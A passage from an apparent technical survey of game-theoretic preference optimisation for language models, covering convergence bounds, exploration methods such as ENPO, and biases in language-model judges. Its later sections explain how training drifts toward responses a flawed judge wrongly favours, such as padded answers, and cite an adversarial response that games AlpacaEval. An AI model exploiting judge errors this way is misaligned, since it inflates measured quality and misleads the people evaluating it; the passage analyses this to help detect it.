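Since log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8, the divergence falls by at least η[P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2] − η²/8. A rival that wins by a clear margin therefore pulls the policy towards itself. The divergence can't go below zero, so no rival can keep winning forever. Summing over T rounds gives

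(average of P(π ≻ π_t)) − 1/2 ≤ KL(π‖π_1)/(ηT) + η/8.

With the best choice of η, the average of the T policies has a duality gap of at most √(2D/T), where D is the largest divergence of any rival from the starting policy. Wu and colleagues prove the same O(1/√T) rate for SPPO, as do Zhang and colleagues for INPO.

Starting from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), D is log 4, so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes up to 27,700 rounds. For a language model, even if we consider only rivals within a divergence of 10 from the starting policy, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes up to 2,000 rounds. After three rounds, the bound on the gap is 2.6, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

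The average policy also takes a lot of storage, because the developer has to keep all T models. Storing 2,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 32 terabytes. In practice, developers keep a single model, usually the last.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Without a KL penalty, the last self-play policy can circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. With a penalty, Zhang and colleagues prove that the last INPO policy's divergence from the penalised equilibrium falls as O(1/T). The duality gap can be as large as a multiple of the square root of this divergence, so the result guarantees only an O(1/√T) rate for the gap.

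A constant step size can do better. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that each round of the exact penalised update multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ητ, if η is at most 4τ/(1 + 4τ²). With τ = 0.1, the largest allowed step is 0.385, and the divergence halves at least once every 18 rounds. In the three-response example, with π_ref = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the first step of this size reduces the divergence by about 7%, compared with the guaranteed 4%. With τ = 0.01, the guaranteed halving time rises to about 1,700 rounds, because a weaker penalty both slows the contraction and requires smaller steps.

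A strong penalty speeds up convergence, but the resulting equilibrium policy can lose to another policy π by up to τ KL(π‖π_ref), where τ is the penalty strength. Reaching a gap of ε in the original game therefore requires shrinking τ in proportion to ε, which brings the number of rounds back to about 1/ε².

Better updates avoid the small steps. The ideal is the proximal-point update,

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1})),

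which responds to the policy it is about to produce. The learner can't compute this directly because π_{t+1} appears on both sides. EGPO approximates it with a trial step, and optimistic methods approximate it by predicting the next win rates from the last ones. Chen and colleagues, in their work on the game without a KL penalty, compare the resulting round counts, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the last row. ONPO is an optimistic relative of INPO.

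| Method | Rounds for a duality gap of ε | Policy with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/ε² | Average |
| MPO | 1/ε² | Last |
| ONPO | 1/ε | Average |
| EGPO | 1/ε | Last |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/ε) | Last |

### Optimistic multiplicative weights

The method in the last row updates the policy by

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η[2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

The method counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones, so a response whose win rate is falling gains less than it would under ordinary self-play. Each round needs one new set of win rates, while EGPO needs two.

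Near the equilibrium of the three-response example, a round with η = 1 reduces the divergence by about 2.7%. At that rate, the gap shrinks tenfold every 166 rounds. This convergence is linear, so each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of rounds. Ordinary self-play increases the divergence by about the same percentage per round.

Chen and colleagues' theorem applies after an initial "burn-in" period and requires an equilibrium with full support, meaning one that gives every response a nonzero probability. Wei and colleagues had proved linear convergence in 2020 for games with a single equilibrium, but their bound on the burn-in contains a factor of 3^18, or about 390 million, for the three-response game. The corresponding factor in Chen and colleagues' bound is 1/p⁶, where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. For the three-response game, p = 2/9, so the factor is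 about 8,300.

Language models don't meet the full-support condition. Under a full-support equilibrium, every response must win exactly half its comparisons with the equilibrium policy, and a string of random characters won't. The condition also fails whenever one response beats all the others, as happens in most of Hosseini and colleagues' samples. Even if the condition held, p could be no larger than 10^−500 for 100-token responses, and the bound on the burn-in would be enormous.

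Chen and colleagues tested the method on random games with 10 or 100 responses, not on language models. In the 10-response games it converged linearly every time, while the penalised methods stalled at a gap set by the penalty. SPPO, MPO and ONPO didn't converge with ten gradient steps per round, even after an extensive search for good settings. They may have the same problem in language-model training, where the updates are also inexact.

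### From rounds to queries

Dueling bandits are the simplest case in which every comparison takes a query. After showing a response y and receiving the answer o, the learner can record o/π_t(y) for y and zero for every other response. These records are correct on average for every response, but they are very noisy for responses the learner rarely shows. This noise multiplies the number of queries needed by K, the number of responses. Dudík and colleagues show that the learner's total shortfall over Q queries can be kept to about √(QK log K), so reaching an average shortfall of ε takes roughly K log K/ε² queries, which is manageable for ten responses but infeasible for 10^500.

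To do better, the learner has to use the pairs it has seen compared to infer preferences between pairs it hasn't. Wang and colleagues reduce learning from general preferences to finding an equilibrium between two reward-based learners, so existing guarantees for such games apply. The number of responses then matters less than the complexity of the functions the learner uses to generalise. Ye and colleagues object that both approaches update the policy after every comparison, which isn't feasible with a large language model.

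Their own theorems assume a finite list of M candidate preference functions that includes the true one. With a fixed dataset of n comparisons, their cautious method finds a policy whose worst payoff against any rival falls short of 1/2 by at most

√(32 C log(20M)/n),

with 95% confidence. The shortfall is half the duality gap. C is the coverage coefficient, which compares a candidate function's squared average error when the equilibrium policy meets its worst rival with the function's mean squared error on the data.

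Rare responses in the data make C large. In the three-response example without a penalty, C can be as high as 31 for the earlier dataset, in which only one response in a hundred is b. If all three responses are equally common, C is at most 1.4. For a million candidate functions and a shortfall of 0.05, the theorem requires 6.7 million comparisons in the first case and 300,000 in the second. Filling in the whole table directly takes only 2,900 queries, so the theorem is more useful for identifying what affects the number of comparisons than for estimating how many to collect.

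The list of candidates is also much longer for real networks. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^(1.28 × 10^11) functions. Even with C = 1, the formula would require about 10^15 comparisons. Real preference models learn from far fewer, so the number of functions they can represent greatly overstates their complexity.

### Covering the responses that the next policy will favour

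Coverage matters within a single round too. Rosset and colleagues bound the squared distance between the policy that DNO's regression produces and the exact update. The bound is proportional to a coverage coefficient divided by the number of training pairs. The coefficient is large if the next policy favours responses that are rare in the training data. The regression may fit every sampled pair well and still give the wrong probability to a response that was not sampled.

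If the data come from the current policy, the step size limits this risk. Win rates are at most 1 and log Z_t at least η/2, so one exact self-play update can multiply a response's probability by at most e^(η/2). With η = 1 this factor is 1.65, so the current policy's samples cover the next policy well. With η = 200, as in the INPO experiments, the limit is about 10^43. Small steps make each round easy to learn but require many rounds. Adding responses from a stronger model can improve coverage in a single round if the next policy should move towards that model.

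Small steps don't guarantee good coverage over a whole run. A response may have a probability of 10^−11 that should increase in every round, but the learner can't detect this unless it samples the response at least once.

### Sending out a second policy to explore

Ye and colleagues deal with this by training two policies. The main policy is the equilibrium of the best-fitting preference function. The other, called the enhancer, chooses responses whose results against the main policy are most uncertain given the past data. They measure this uncertainty by how far any candidate preference function's predictions for those matches can differ from the best-fitting function's, relative to how much the two differ on the past data. The learner then queries the oracle about pairs with one response from each policy.

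Ye and colleagues' online theorem needs no assumption about the coverage of existing data. The number of rounds T must be at least twice the eluder coefficient, which measures how often a learner that fits all the old pairs can still be wrong about new ones. Each round takes 18T log(2TM/δ)/ε² queries, where M is the number of candidates, δ is the chance of failure and ε is now the shortfall. If ten rounds are enough, then with a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, each round takes 1.4 million queries, for a total of 14 million. The theorem guarantees only that one of the ten policies is good, and Ye and colleagues propose using a validation set to pick it.

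In the experiments, the enhancer was the winner of the four-response tournament mentioned earlier. This makes any given response at most four times as likely as it is under the main policy, so the enhancer rarely finds responses that the main policy almost never writes.

### A game in which INPO learns nothing

INPO has no separate exploring policy, and Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO performs very badly as a result. The game has three possible responses, which we can call strong, common and weak. The strong response always beats the common one, the common one always beats the weak one, and strong and weak tie. The reference policy gives the strong and weak responses probability e^(−1/(4τ)) each and almost always answers with the common one.

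For τ = 0.01, that probability is 1.4 × 10^−11. INPO starts by drawing pairs from the reference policy, and in practically every pair both responses are the common one. The two log-ratios then cancel, so the loss is the same for every policy and its gradient is zero. The policy doesn't change, and the next round goes the same way. According to the theorem, after 900 million pairs INPO still has at least a 95% chance of having learnt nothing.

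A policy that always gives the strong response beats the reference policy almost every time. Its KL penalty is τ × 1/(4τ) = 1/4, so its payoff is about 0.75, and the reference policy has a duality gap of about 0.5. At the penalised equilibrium for τ = 0.01, the strong response has a probability of about 78%.

The number of samples INPO needs thus grows as e^(1/(4τ)), because the construction makes the strong response rarer as τ falls. Weakening the penalty in a given training run doesn't by itself make good responses harder to find. The penalty determines how rare a response can be and still be worth finding. If a language model writes a good answer once in a thousand attempts, INPO will find it at any τ. The result is more worrying for problems that the starting model almost never solves, such as a difficult proof.

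### Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization

The remedy from Nan and colleagues, called ENPO, resembles the two-policy method of Ye and colleagues but needs no preference model and no routine for computing equilibria. Round t works as follows:

1. Draw t pairs, each with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and add them to all the pairs from previous rounds.
2. Draw t opponents from the current policy. Compare every stored response with each of them to estimate its win rate against that policy.
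3. Train the next policy on the squared difference between its log-ratios and those the penalised update requires. Add a supervised term that rewards a high probability for responses the current policy has just written.
4. Choose a new explorer. It favours responses about which the new policy and some alternative policy disagree strongly, although the two agree closely on the stored pairs.

The supervised term stabilises training by keeping the new policy near the current one. It doesn't encourage exploration, so finding rare responses depends entirely on the explorer. In the hard game, the stored pairs at first contain only the common response, so they can't distinguish between any two policies. The explorer can switch to a policy that often gives the strong response, and a few queries then show that this response wins.

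This works because the theorem gives the explorer a finite list of policies that includes the equilibrium. With a neural network, finding weights that produce the unseen response would be most of the original problem.

Over T rounds, ENPO's total regret, its summed shortfall against the best fixed policy, grows roughly as √T, without a factor exponential in 1/τ. This gives the average policy a gap of order 1/√T. But round t takes t²(t + 1) queries, because the learner compares every stored response with opponents from the latest policy. A hundred rounds take about 26 million queries. The total grows as T⁴, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds and 256 times as many queries. Nan and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the batch size.

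The bound's constants are also large. In the hard game with τ = 0.01, the bound takes more than 10^13 rounds to fall below the reference policy's shortfall of 0.25, while INPO would need about 72 billion samples on average to find the strong response. ENPO should do far better than its bound here, since its explorer can find the strong response almost at once. But its guarantee beats INPO's exponential sample count only when the penalty is very weak.

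A variant, BENPO, has a total duality gap that grows only as log T. It fits a preference model, computes the model's equilibrium exactly and searches all possible responses for the most uncertain opponent. The KL penalty helps by keeping the duality gap to at most 4/τ times a squared error in the estimated preferences. With τ = 0.0025, this bound is smaller than the error itself only when the error is below about 0.0006.

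### Exploration in a language model

For language models, Nan and colleagues use a simplified version, DENPO, which replaces the search for an explorer with a DPO loss. For each stored pair, the preferred response is the one whose probability rose more in the last policy update, so the explorer moves further in the same direction.

This kind of exploration differs from the one in the theorem. In the hard game, nearly every pair would contain the common response twice, so the DPO loss would have no gradient and the explorer would stay at the reference policy. The supervised term would make the common response even more likely. DENPO would therefore get stuck, as INPO does.

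The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The oracle was a reward model, so its preferences contained no cycles. The table gives averages over three training runs. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The starting model scored 28.61% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.40% on Arena-Hard.

| Step size η | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
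|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 45.81% | 44.29% | 50.83% | 50.70% |
| 267 | 44.15% | 45.54% | 48.57% | 53.07% |
| 533 | 39.61% | 47.48% | 38.70% | 51.43% |
| 1,067 | 26.77% | 47.93% | 17.67% | 55.10% |

DENPO clearly tolerates large steps better than INPO. At the smallest step the two methods are about equal, so there is no sign that exploration found good responses that INPO missed. The supervised term is a simpler explanation, since it restrains the policy when the rest of the loss would otherwise change it a lot, but the results don't separate its effect from the explorer's. INPO also did best at the smallest step tested, so an even smaller one might have narrowed DENPO's lead of 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

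DENPO used eight queries per prompt in each round, compared with INPO's ten, but it trained two policies and took 15.9 GPU-hours per round to INPO's 7.2. In one run, Nan and colleagues gave INPO six rounds to match the compute used in DENPO's three. INPO got worse with the extra training. Its best scores across the six rounds were 45.22% on AlpacaEval 2 and 51.8% on Arena-Hard, below DENPO's final scores of 46.46% and 54.0%.

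### How well the assumptions fit language models

The ENPO theorem assumes that the policy class is finite and contains the exact update of every policy in it, except for policies already close to the equilibrium. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so the exact update may not be possible with any setting of the weights. Larger networks can come closer, but nobody can check how close without knowing the exact update.

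The theorem also requires the log-ratio between any two policies to be at most V/τ for every response, where V is a constant that appears in the bound. With τ = 0.1, a ratio of e^25, like the average in the RLHF run mentioned earlier, requires V = 2.5, which is harmless, but V must be large enough for the most extreme response. The condition fails if the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, as it did in the DENPO experiments, because a response can then have zero probability under one policy but not under another.

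Exact minimisation is the assumption furthest from practice. At τ = 0.0025, the ENPO theorem sets η to about 0.005, while the experiments with that penalty used η = 133 or 267. As in the earlier SPPO and INPO experiments, the policy surely changed much less than the step size implies. With exact updates at η = 0.005, the penalised update is guaranteed to halve the divergence from the equilibrium only after about 55,000 rounds, and the experiments ran for three rounds.

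## Errors in the oracle that more samples do not remove

More queries bring a sampled win rate closer to the oracle's own probability. If the oracle is a model used in place of people, that probability may be wrong, and extra queries then give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Let P be the preferences the developer cares about and Q the oracle's preferences.

### Random and systematic errors

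Random errors do surprisingly little harm. If the oracle starts from the true preference but reverses each answer with probability q, then

Q(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2).

Every winning margin shrinks by the same factor, so the equilibrium does not change. With q = 0.2, margins are 60% of their true size, and the learner needs about 2.8 times as many queries to tell two closely matched responses apart. In the penalised game, however, the errors have the same effect as making the penalty two thirds stronger.

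A judge that favours long answers makes the same systematic error on every repeat, so averaging its answers can't remove it. More data may not help a trained oracle either. Latham and Moharrami (2026) note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that if the true reward lies outside the family of models being fitted, the resulting error need not vanish as the dataset grows.

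### A bound for an oracle that is nearly right everywhere

Suppose Q is within ε of P on every pair, and π̂ is an equilibrium policy for Q. For any rival π,

P(π̂ ≻ π) = Σ π̂(y) π(y') P(y ≻ y') ≥ Σ π̂(y) π(y') [Q(y ≻ y') − ε] = Q(π̂ ≻ π) − ε ≥ 1/2 − ε.

The last step holds because no rival beats π̂ under Q. So an oracle that is never off by more than five percentage points gives a policy that wins at least 45% of the time against any rival. If training stops early, with a duality gap of g under Q, the guaranteed win rate becomes 1/2 − g/2 − ε. More rounds and queries can reduce g but not ε.

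The policy itself may still change a lot. For the penalised game, Horwitz and colleagues prove a result that, in its simplest case, bounds the KL divergence between the equilibria for P and Q by (ε/τ)². With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25. With the same ε and the penalty from the INPO experiments, τ of about 0.0017, the bound is around 865, which allows almost any change.

### Training looks for the oracle's mistakes

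The bound requires the oracle's error to be small on every pair, but developers can only measure an average. Suppose the reference policy writes a padded, repetitive answer once in 1,000 attempts. People always prefer an ordinary answer to a padded one, but the oracle always prefers the padded one. All other pairs are ties, and the oracle judges them correctly. The oracle's average error on pairs drawn from the reference policy is then only 0.002.

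Under Q, however, the padded answer beats every other answer, so the equilibrium policy always gives it. That policy loses almost every true comparison with the reference policy. Self-play moves quickly toward this policy, and with η = 1 and exact win rates, the padded answer's share rises from 0.1% to half in 14 rounds.

A strong enough KL penalty helps. At equilibrium, the padded answer has a probability of 13% with τ = 0.1 and 96% with τ = 0.05. Errors on rare answers are also somewhat less harmful, because the learner can't exploit an error on an answer it never samples.

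The example is extreme, but the same selection effect occurs in ordinary cases. Each update raises the probability of the responses with the highest measured win rates, and some of those win rates are highest because of the oracle's errors.

### Biases in language-model judges

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, tested the effect of presentation order by showing pairs of responses both ways round. When asked about overall quality, judges gave the same verdict both times in 70.3% of comparisons. In 16.4% they chose whichever response came first, and in 5.4% whichever came second. Consistency was lower on narrower criteria, at about 62% for relevance and truthfulness. It also varied by language, from 60.3% in English to 73.4% in Urdu.

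People may also prefer longer answers, so a judge's preference for length is an error only where it differs from theirs. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than human annotators did and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about two points less. When annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

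Another design uses pairs that ought to tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes pairs of identical responses, pairs in which one response is padded to make it longer, and pairs with the same content with and without formatting. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the feature being tested minus the share against it. But the order of the responses can distort these scores. The longer response came first in 34 of the 50 length pairs, and the formatted one came first in every style pair. A judge that always chose the first response would therefore score 0.36 for length bias and 1 for style bias, so the judge needs to see each pair in both orders.

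A judge's favouritism towards its own writing is harder to isolate because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, the judge may prefer its own text because that text is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer. If the model that wrote an answer ranks it higher than other judges do, the answer's quality can't explain the difference.

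In self-play, both responses come from the same policy, so a judge's preference for one company's models would cancel out. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that the underlying preference is for low-perplexity text, to which the judge itself assigns a high probability. The judge can assign a higher probability to one sample from a policy than to another, so the policy can still drift towards the judge's style during training.

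### Querying both orders

Order bias is the easiest of these errors to remove. If coming first adds b to a response's chance P of winning, the oracle returns P + b when that response comes first and P − b when it comes second, and the average is P. Averaging also makes the two responses' chances of winning add up to one, which the equilibrium theory requires.

The correction is exact only if the bias adds the same amount to every win probability. If the bias shifts the log-odds instead, averaging preserves the direction of a preference but understates its strength. For a response with a true win probability of 73%, shifting the log-odds by 2 in either direction gives answers of 95% and 27%, which average 61%.

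Asking in both orders cancels a constant order bias but doubles the number of queries. Choosing the order at random also cancels the bias on average, without extra queries. Suppose a deterministic judge is consistent on 70% of pairs, and a response's true win rate is one half. Querying one opponent in both orders estimates the win rate with a variance of 0.175, while querying two fresh opponents in random order reduces the variance to 0.125. Using fresh opponents is therefore better for estimating a win rate if sampling them takes little compute.

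Querying both orders is more useful when each verdict matters individually, as in a knockout or a preferred–rejected pair. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only if the two orders agree. If they agree for 70% of pairs, this takes an average of 2.9 queries per usable pair, and the pairs kept are disproportionately the easy ones.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of the two responses reduces preference cycles. Averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than assigning the order at random when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, but slightly more with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Order affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on over 96% of instructions, so its averages were close to one half and small fluctuations decided the winners.

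None of this touches a preference for length or style, since the judge favours the same response in either position.

### Are the cycles real?

A reward model ignores cycles in the oracle's preferences. This does little harm if the cycles are mistakes, but if they reflect real preferences, only the equilibrium policy accounts for them properly.

Xu and colleagues had each judge compare three models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions and counted how often its preferences formed a cycle. They repeated this for four sets of models. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured intransitivity in a Llama-3 judge on two preference datasets, varying the order of presentation. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues checked PairRM, the oracle used in SPPO, in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026).

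| Judge | Source | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Ahmed and colleagues | 1.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |
| Three independent coin flips | Calculation | 25% |

The comparison with coin flips suggests that many cycles are artefacts. If three comparisons were decided by coin flips, two of the eight equally likely outcomes would be cycles, and GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to that rate. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were similar in quality, which is when small errors can most easily reverse a preference.

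Some developers therefore clean cycles out of their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model, then fits Bradley-Terry scores. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters cycles out, assuming that a true ranking exists and that most cycles are random measurement error. The paper acknowledges that this can delete valid preferences if the assumption is wrong.

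There is also evidence that some cycles have causes other than noise. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Asking it to reason before answering reduced the order bias but increased the number of cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge uses different criteria for different pairs.

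*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a related explanation, that a model's answers mix several orderings that are each coherent. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) found that judging each checklist item separately made preferences more consistent than giving one overall verdict, but didn't eliminate the cycles. We would expect this if part of the inconsistency comes from weighing several criteria at once.

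Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that three annotators are enough. How often this happens depends on how people's rankings are related. If a large population ranked three responses at random, majority preferences would form a cycle about 8.8% of the time, but every majority would be so narrow that the cycle would hardly matter. Cycles with large majorities need systematic disagreement, such as three sizeable groups with conflicting priorities.

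The rates in the table give some idea of what the equilibrium adds for a given oracle, but they can't settle how often human preferences are cyclic, because none of them comes from people. The earlier bound applies again, with a Bradley-Terry model as Q and the oracle's preferences as P. If the closest Bradley-Terry model is within ε of the oracle on every pair, a policy that always gives the model's top-scoring response wins with probability at least 1/2 − ε under the oracle. For PairRM, Ahmed and colleagues found an average discrepancy of 3.1 percentage points. Training could lead the policy toward responses with larger discrepancies, but on typical pairs the equilibrium can gain only a few points.

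Results for whole models are similar. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. The clearest irregularity they describe was a 72% win rate where the other matches implied 68%.

A low rate of cycles can still matter when there are many candidates, because a single cycle at the top leaves no overall winner. About a quarter of Hosseini and colleagues' 64-candidate samples had no overall winner for this reason. *Back to Blackwell* counts cycles separately from cases with no overall winner because cycles may occur only among weak responses, where they do not affect the equilibrium.

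On this evidence, cycles are a weak reason to prefer the equilibrium when the oracle is a single trained judge. INPO's large lead over iterative DPO with a reward model as the oracle fits this conclusion. Cycles are a stronger reason if the oracle represents a divided population, but that requires data on how the population is divided.

### Planning for the worst plausible oracle

Ahmed and colleagues keep the equilibrium game but stop trusting the oracle's exact probabilities. Their policy maximises its payoff against the worst combination of a rival and a set of preferences p near the oracle's:

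max over π of the minimum over π' and p of J(π, π'; p).

The preferences p may differ from Q by at most a total budget ρ, measured as the KL divergence of p from Q on each pair's yes-or-no distribution, summed over all pairs. A budget of 0.2 can move one preference from 50% to 80%, or all 28 preferences among eight responses from 50% to 56%. If the true preferences are within the budget, the policy's payoff is at least its worst-case payoff.

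Finding the worst case exactly is computationally hard, so the method turns it into a game with four players:

1. The leader is the policy the developer will keep.
2. The follower is a rival policy trained to beat it.
3. An adversary bends the preferences in the follower's favour.
4. The last player sets a price on bending them and raises it when the adversary goes over budget.

All four update together by the optimistic rule described earlier. The average leader approaches the best worst-case payoff, up to an error. Without an extra assumption, the theorem's bound on this error can't fall below ρ/(4τ). With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, that is 1, so the guarantee is empty. Ahmed and colleagues say their experiments don't verify any of the guarantees.

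The first experiment used 60 three-response games in which one response beats another narrowly, by 1.5 to 4 percentage points over an even match, and the other two wins are wide. The ordinary equilibrium puts nearly all its probability on the two closely matched responses. If the oracle is wrong about which of them is better, the stronger one can beat the policy. Training with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 raised the worst-case payoff at the same budget by 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049, and improved it in every game. But at an evaluation budget of only 0.05, the policy trained for 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one in all 60 games. The developer therefore has to guess the size of the oracle's errors, and too much caution can make the policy worse.

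Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model to summarise posts, with PairRM as the oracle. The budget here limits the average change per sampled pair, so a budget of 0.01 allows a 50% preference to move to about 57%, and a budget of 0.05 allows it to move to about 66%. Three models not used in training then compared their model's summaries with those of Nash-MD on 1,000 prompts.

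| Budget in training | DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled) | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Five wins out of six under unfamiliar judges is encouraging, but it doesn't show that hedging caused the wins, because the method also replaces Nash-MD's mixture opponent with a trained follower. The judges also disagree about which budget is better, by up to 24 points in Nemotron-3's case.

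### Paying attention to the worst opponents

Horwitz and colleagues' risk-sensitive games give more weight to a response's worse results, instead of simply averaging its results over all opponents. One version uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst share of results. Another uses entropic risk, which includes all results but gives gradually more weight to worse ones.

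In the three-response example, a, b and c each win half the time against the equilibrium policy, but against the worst quarter of opponents their average win rates are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.23. A risk-sensitive update would therefore raise the probability of a and lower that of b. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one policy can still train against itself, and that the risk-adjusted game has a unique equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough.

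Estimating these quantities from samples is harder than estimating an average. Against (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the true value for a in the worst quarter is 0.30. With four sampled opponents, the natural estimate is the lowest of the four results, which averages 0.365 because nearly a third of such samples don't include c. Horwitz and colleagues track this kind of bias with a second, faster-moving estimate and subtract it. In a small simulated game with 15 samples per update, this cut the remaining squared error about fiftyfold.

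The experiments used safety prompts and counted a win only if a judge preferred the response and a separate model rated it safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a policy trained on ordinary averages. Each figure is based on only 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen, and the reported uncertainties are around ten points. On the worst quarter of prompts, risk-sensitive training did worse than the ordinary policy in 7 of 20 comparisons, although the strongest entropic version improved on all four kinds of prompt.

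The risk measure protects against a response that does badly against some opponents, but it doesn't help when the oracle is wrong about all of them. The padded answer from the earlier example beats every ordinary answer under Q, so its worst results look nearly as good as its average. The framework can also apply the risk measure to groups of annotators, which is more relevant to disagreement among people, but the developer needs to know which group each preference came from.

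### Why the training judge cannot find its own errors

In that example, an evaluation with the training oracle would show the final policy beating the reference policy almost every time, but people would almost always prefer the reference policy. Testing on new prompts wouldn't reveal the error, because it checks whether the policy generalises and not whether the oracle is right. The measured win rate may even rise as the policy gets worse.

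A different judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o both in training and as the judge in their DNO experiments. They cite measurements by Li and others (2026) of how much judges favour models trained on related data. The favouritism score averaged about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the two models belonged to the same family.

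Changing the oracle's model family isn't enough either. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B have almost the same bias towards length, though they come from different companies. A policy that learned to write long answers for one would probably score well with the other. Tsai and colleagues also cite Zheng and others (2025), who wrote a single adversarial response that achieved a length-corrected score of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 when it was returned for every prompt.

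Some studies partly check for oracle errors. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* used GPT-5.1 to write and judge its answers, then repeated 50 queries with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found moderate agreement. Horwitz and colleagues tested their policies with preference models not used in training, but those models were trained on the same data and could have the same errors.

The most direct check is to have people compare the finished policy's responses with the reference policy's, since the finished policy's responses are the ones its training selected. About 400 comparisons would estimate its win rate to within five percentage points. That is far fewer than training uses, and it would expose a failure like the padded answer.
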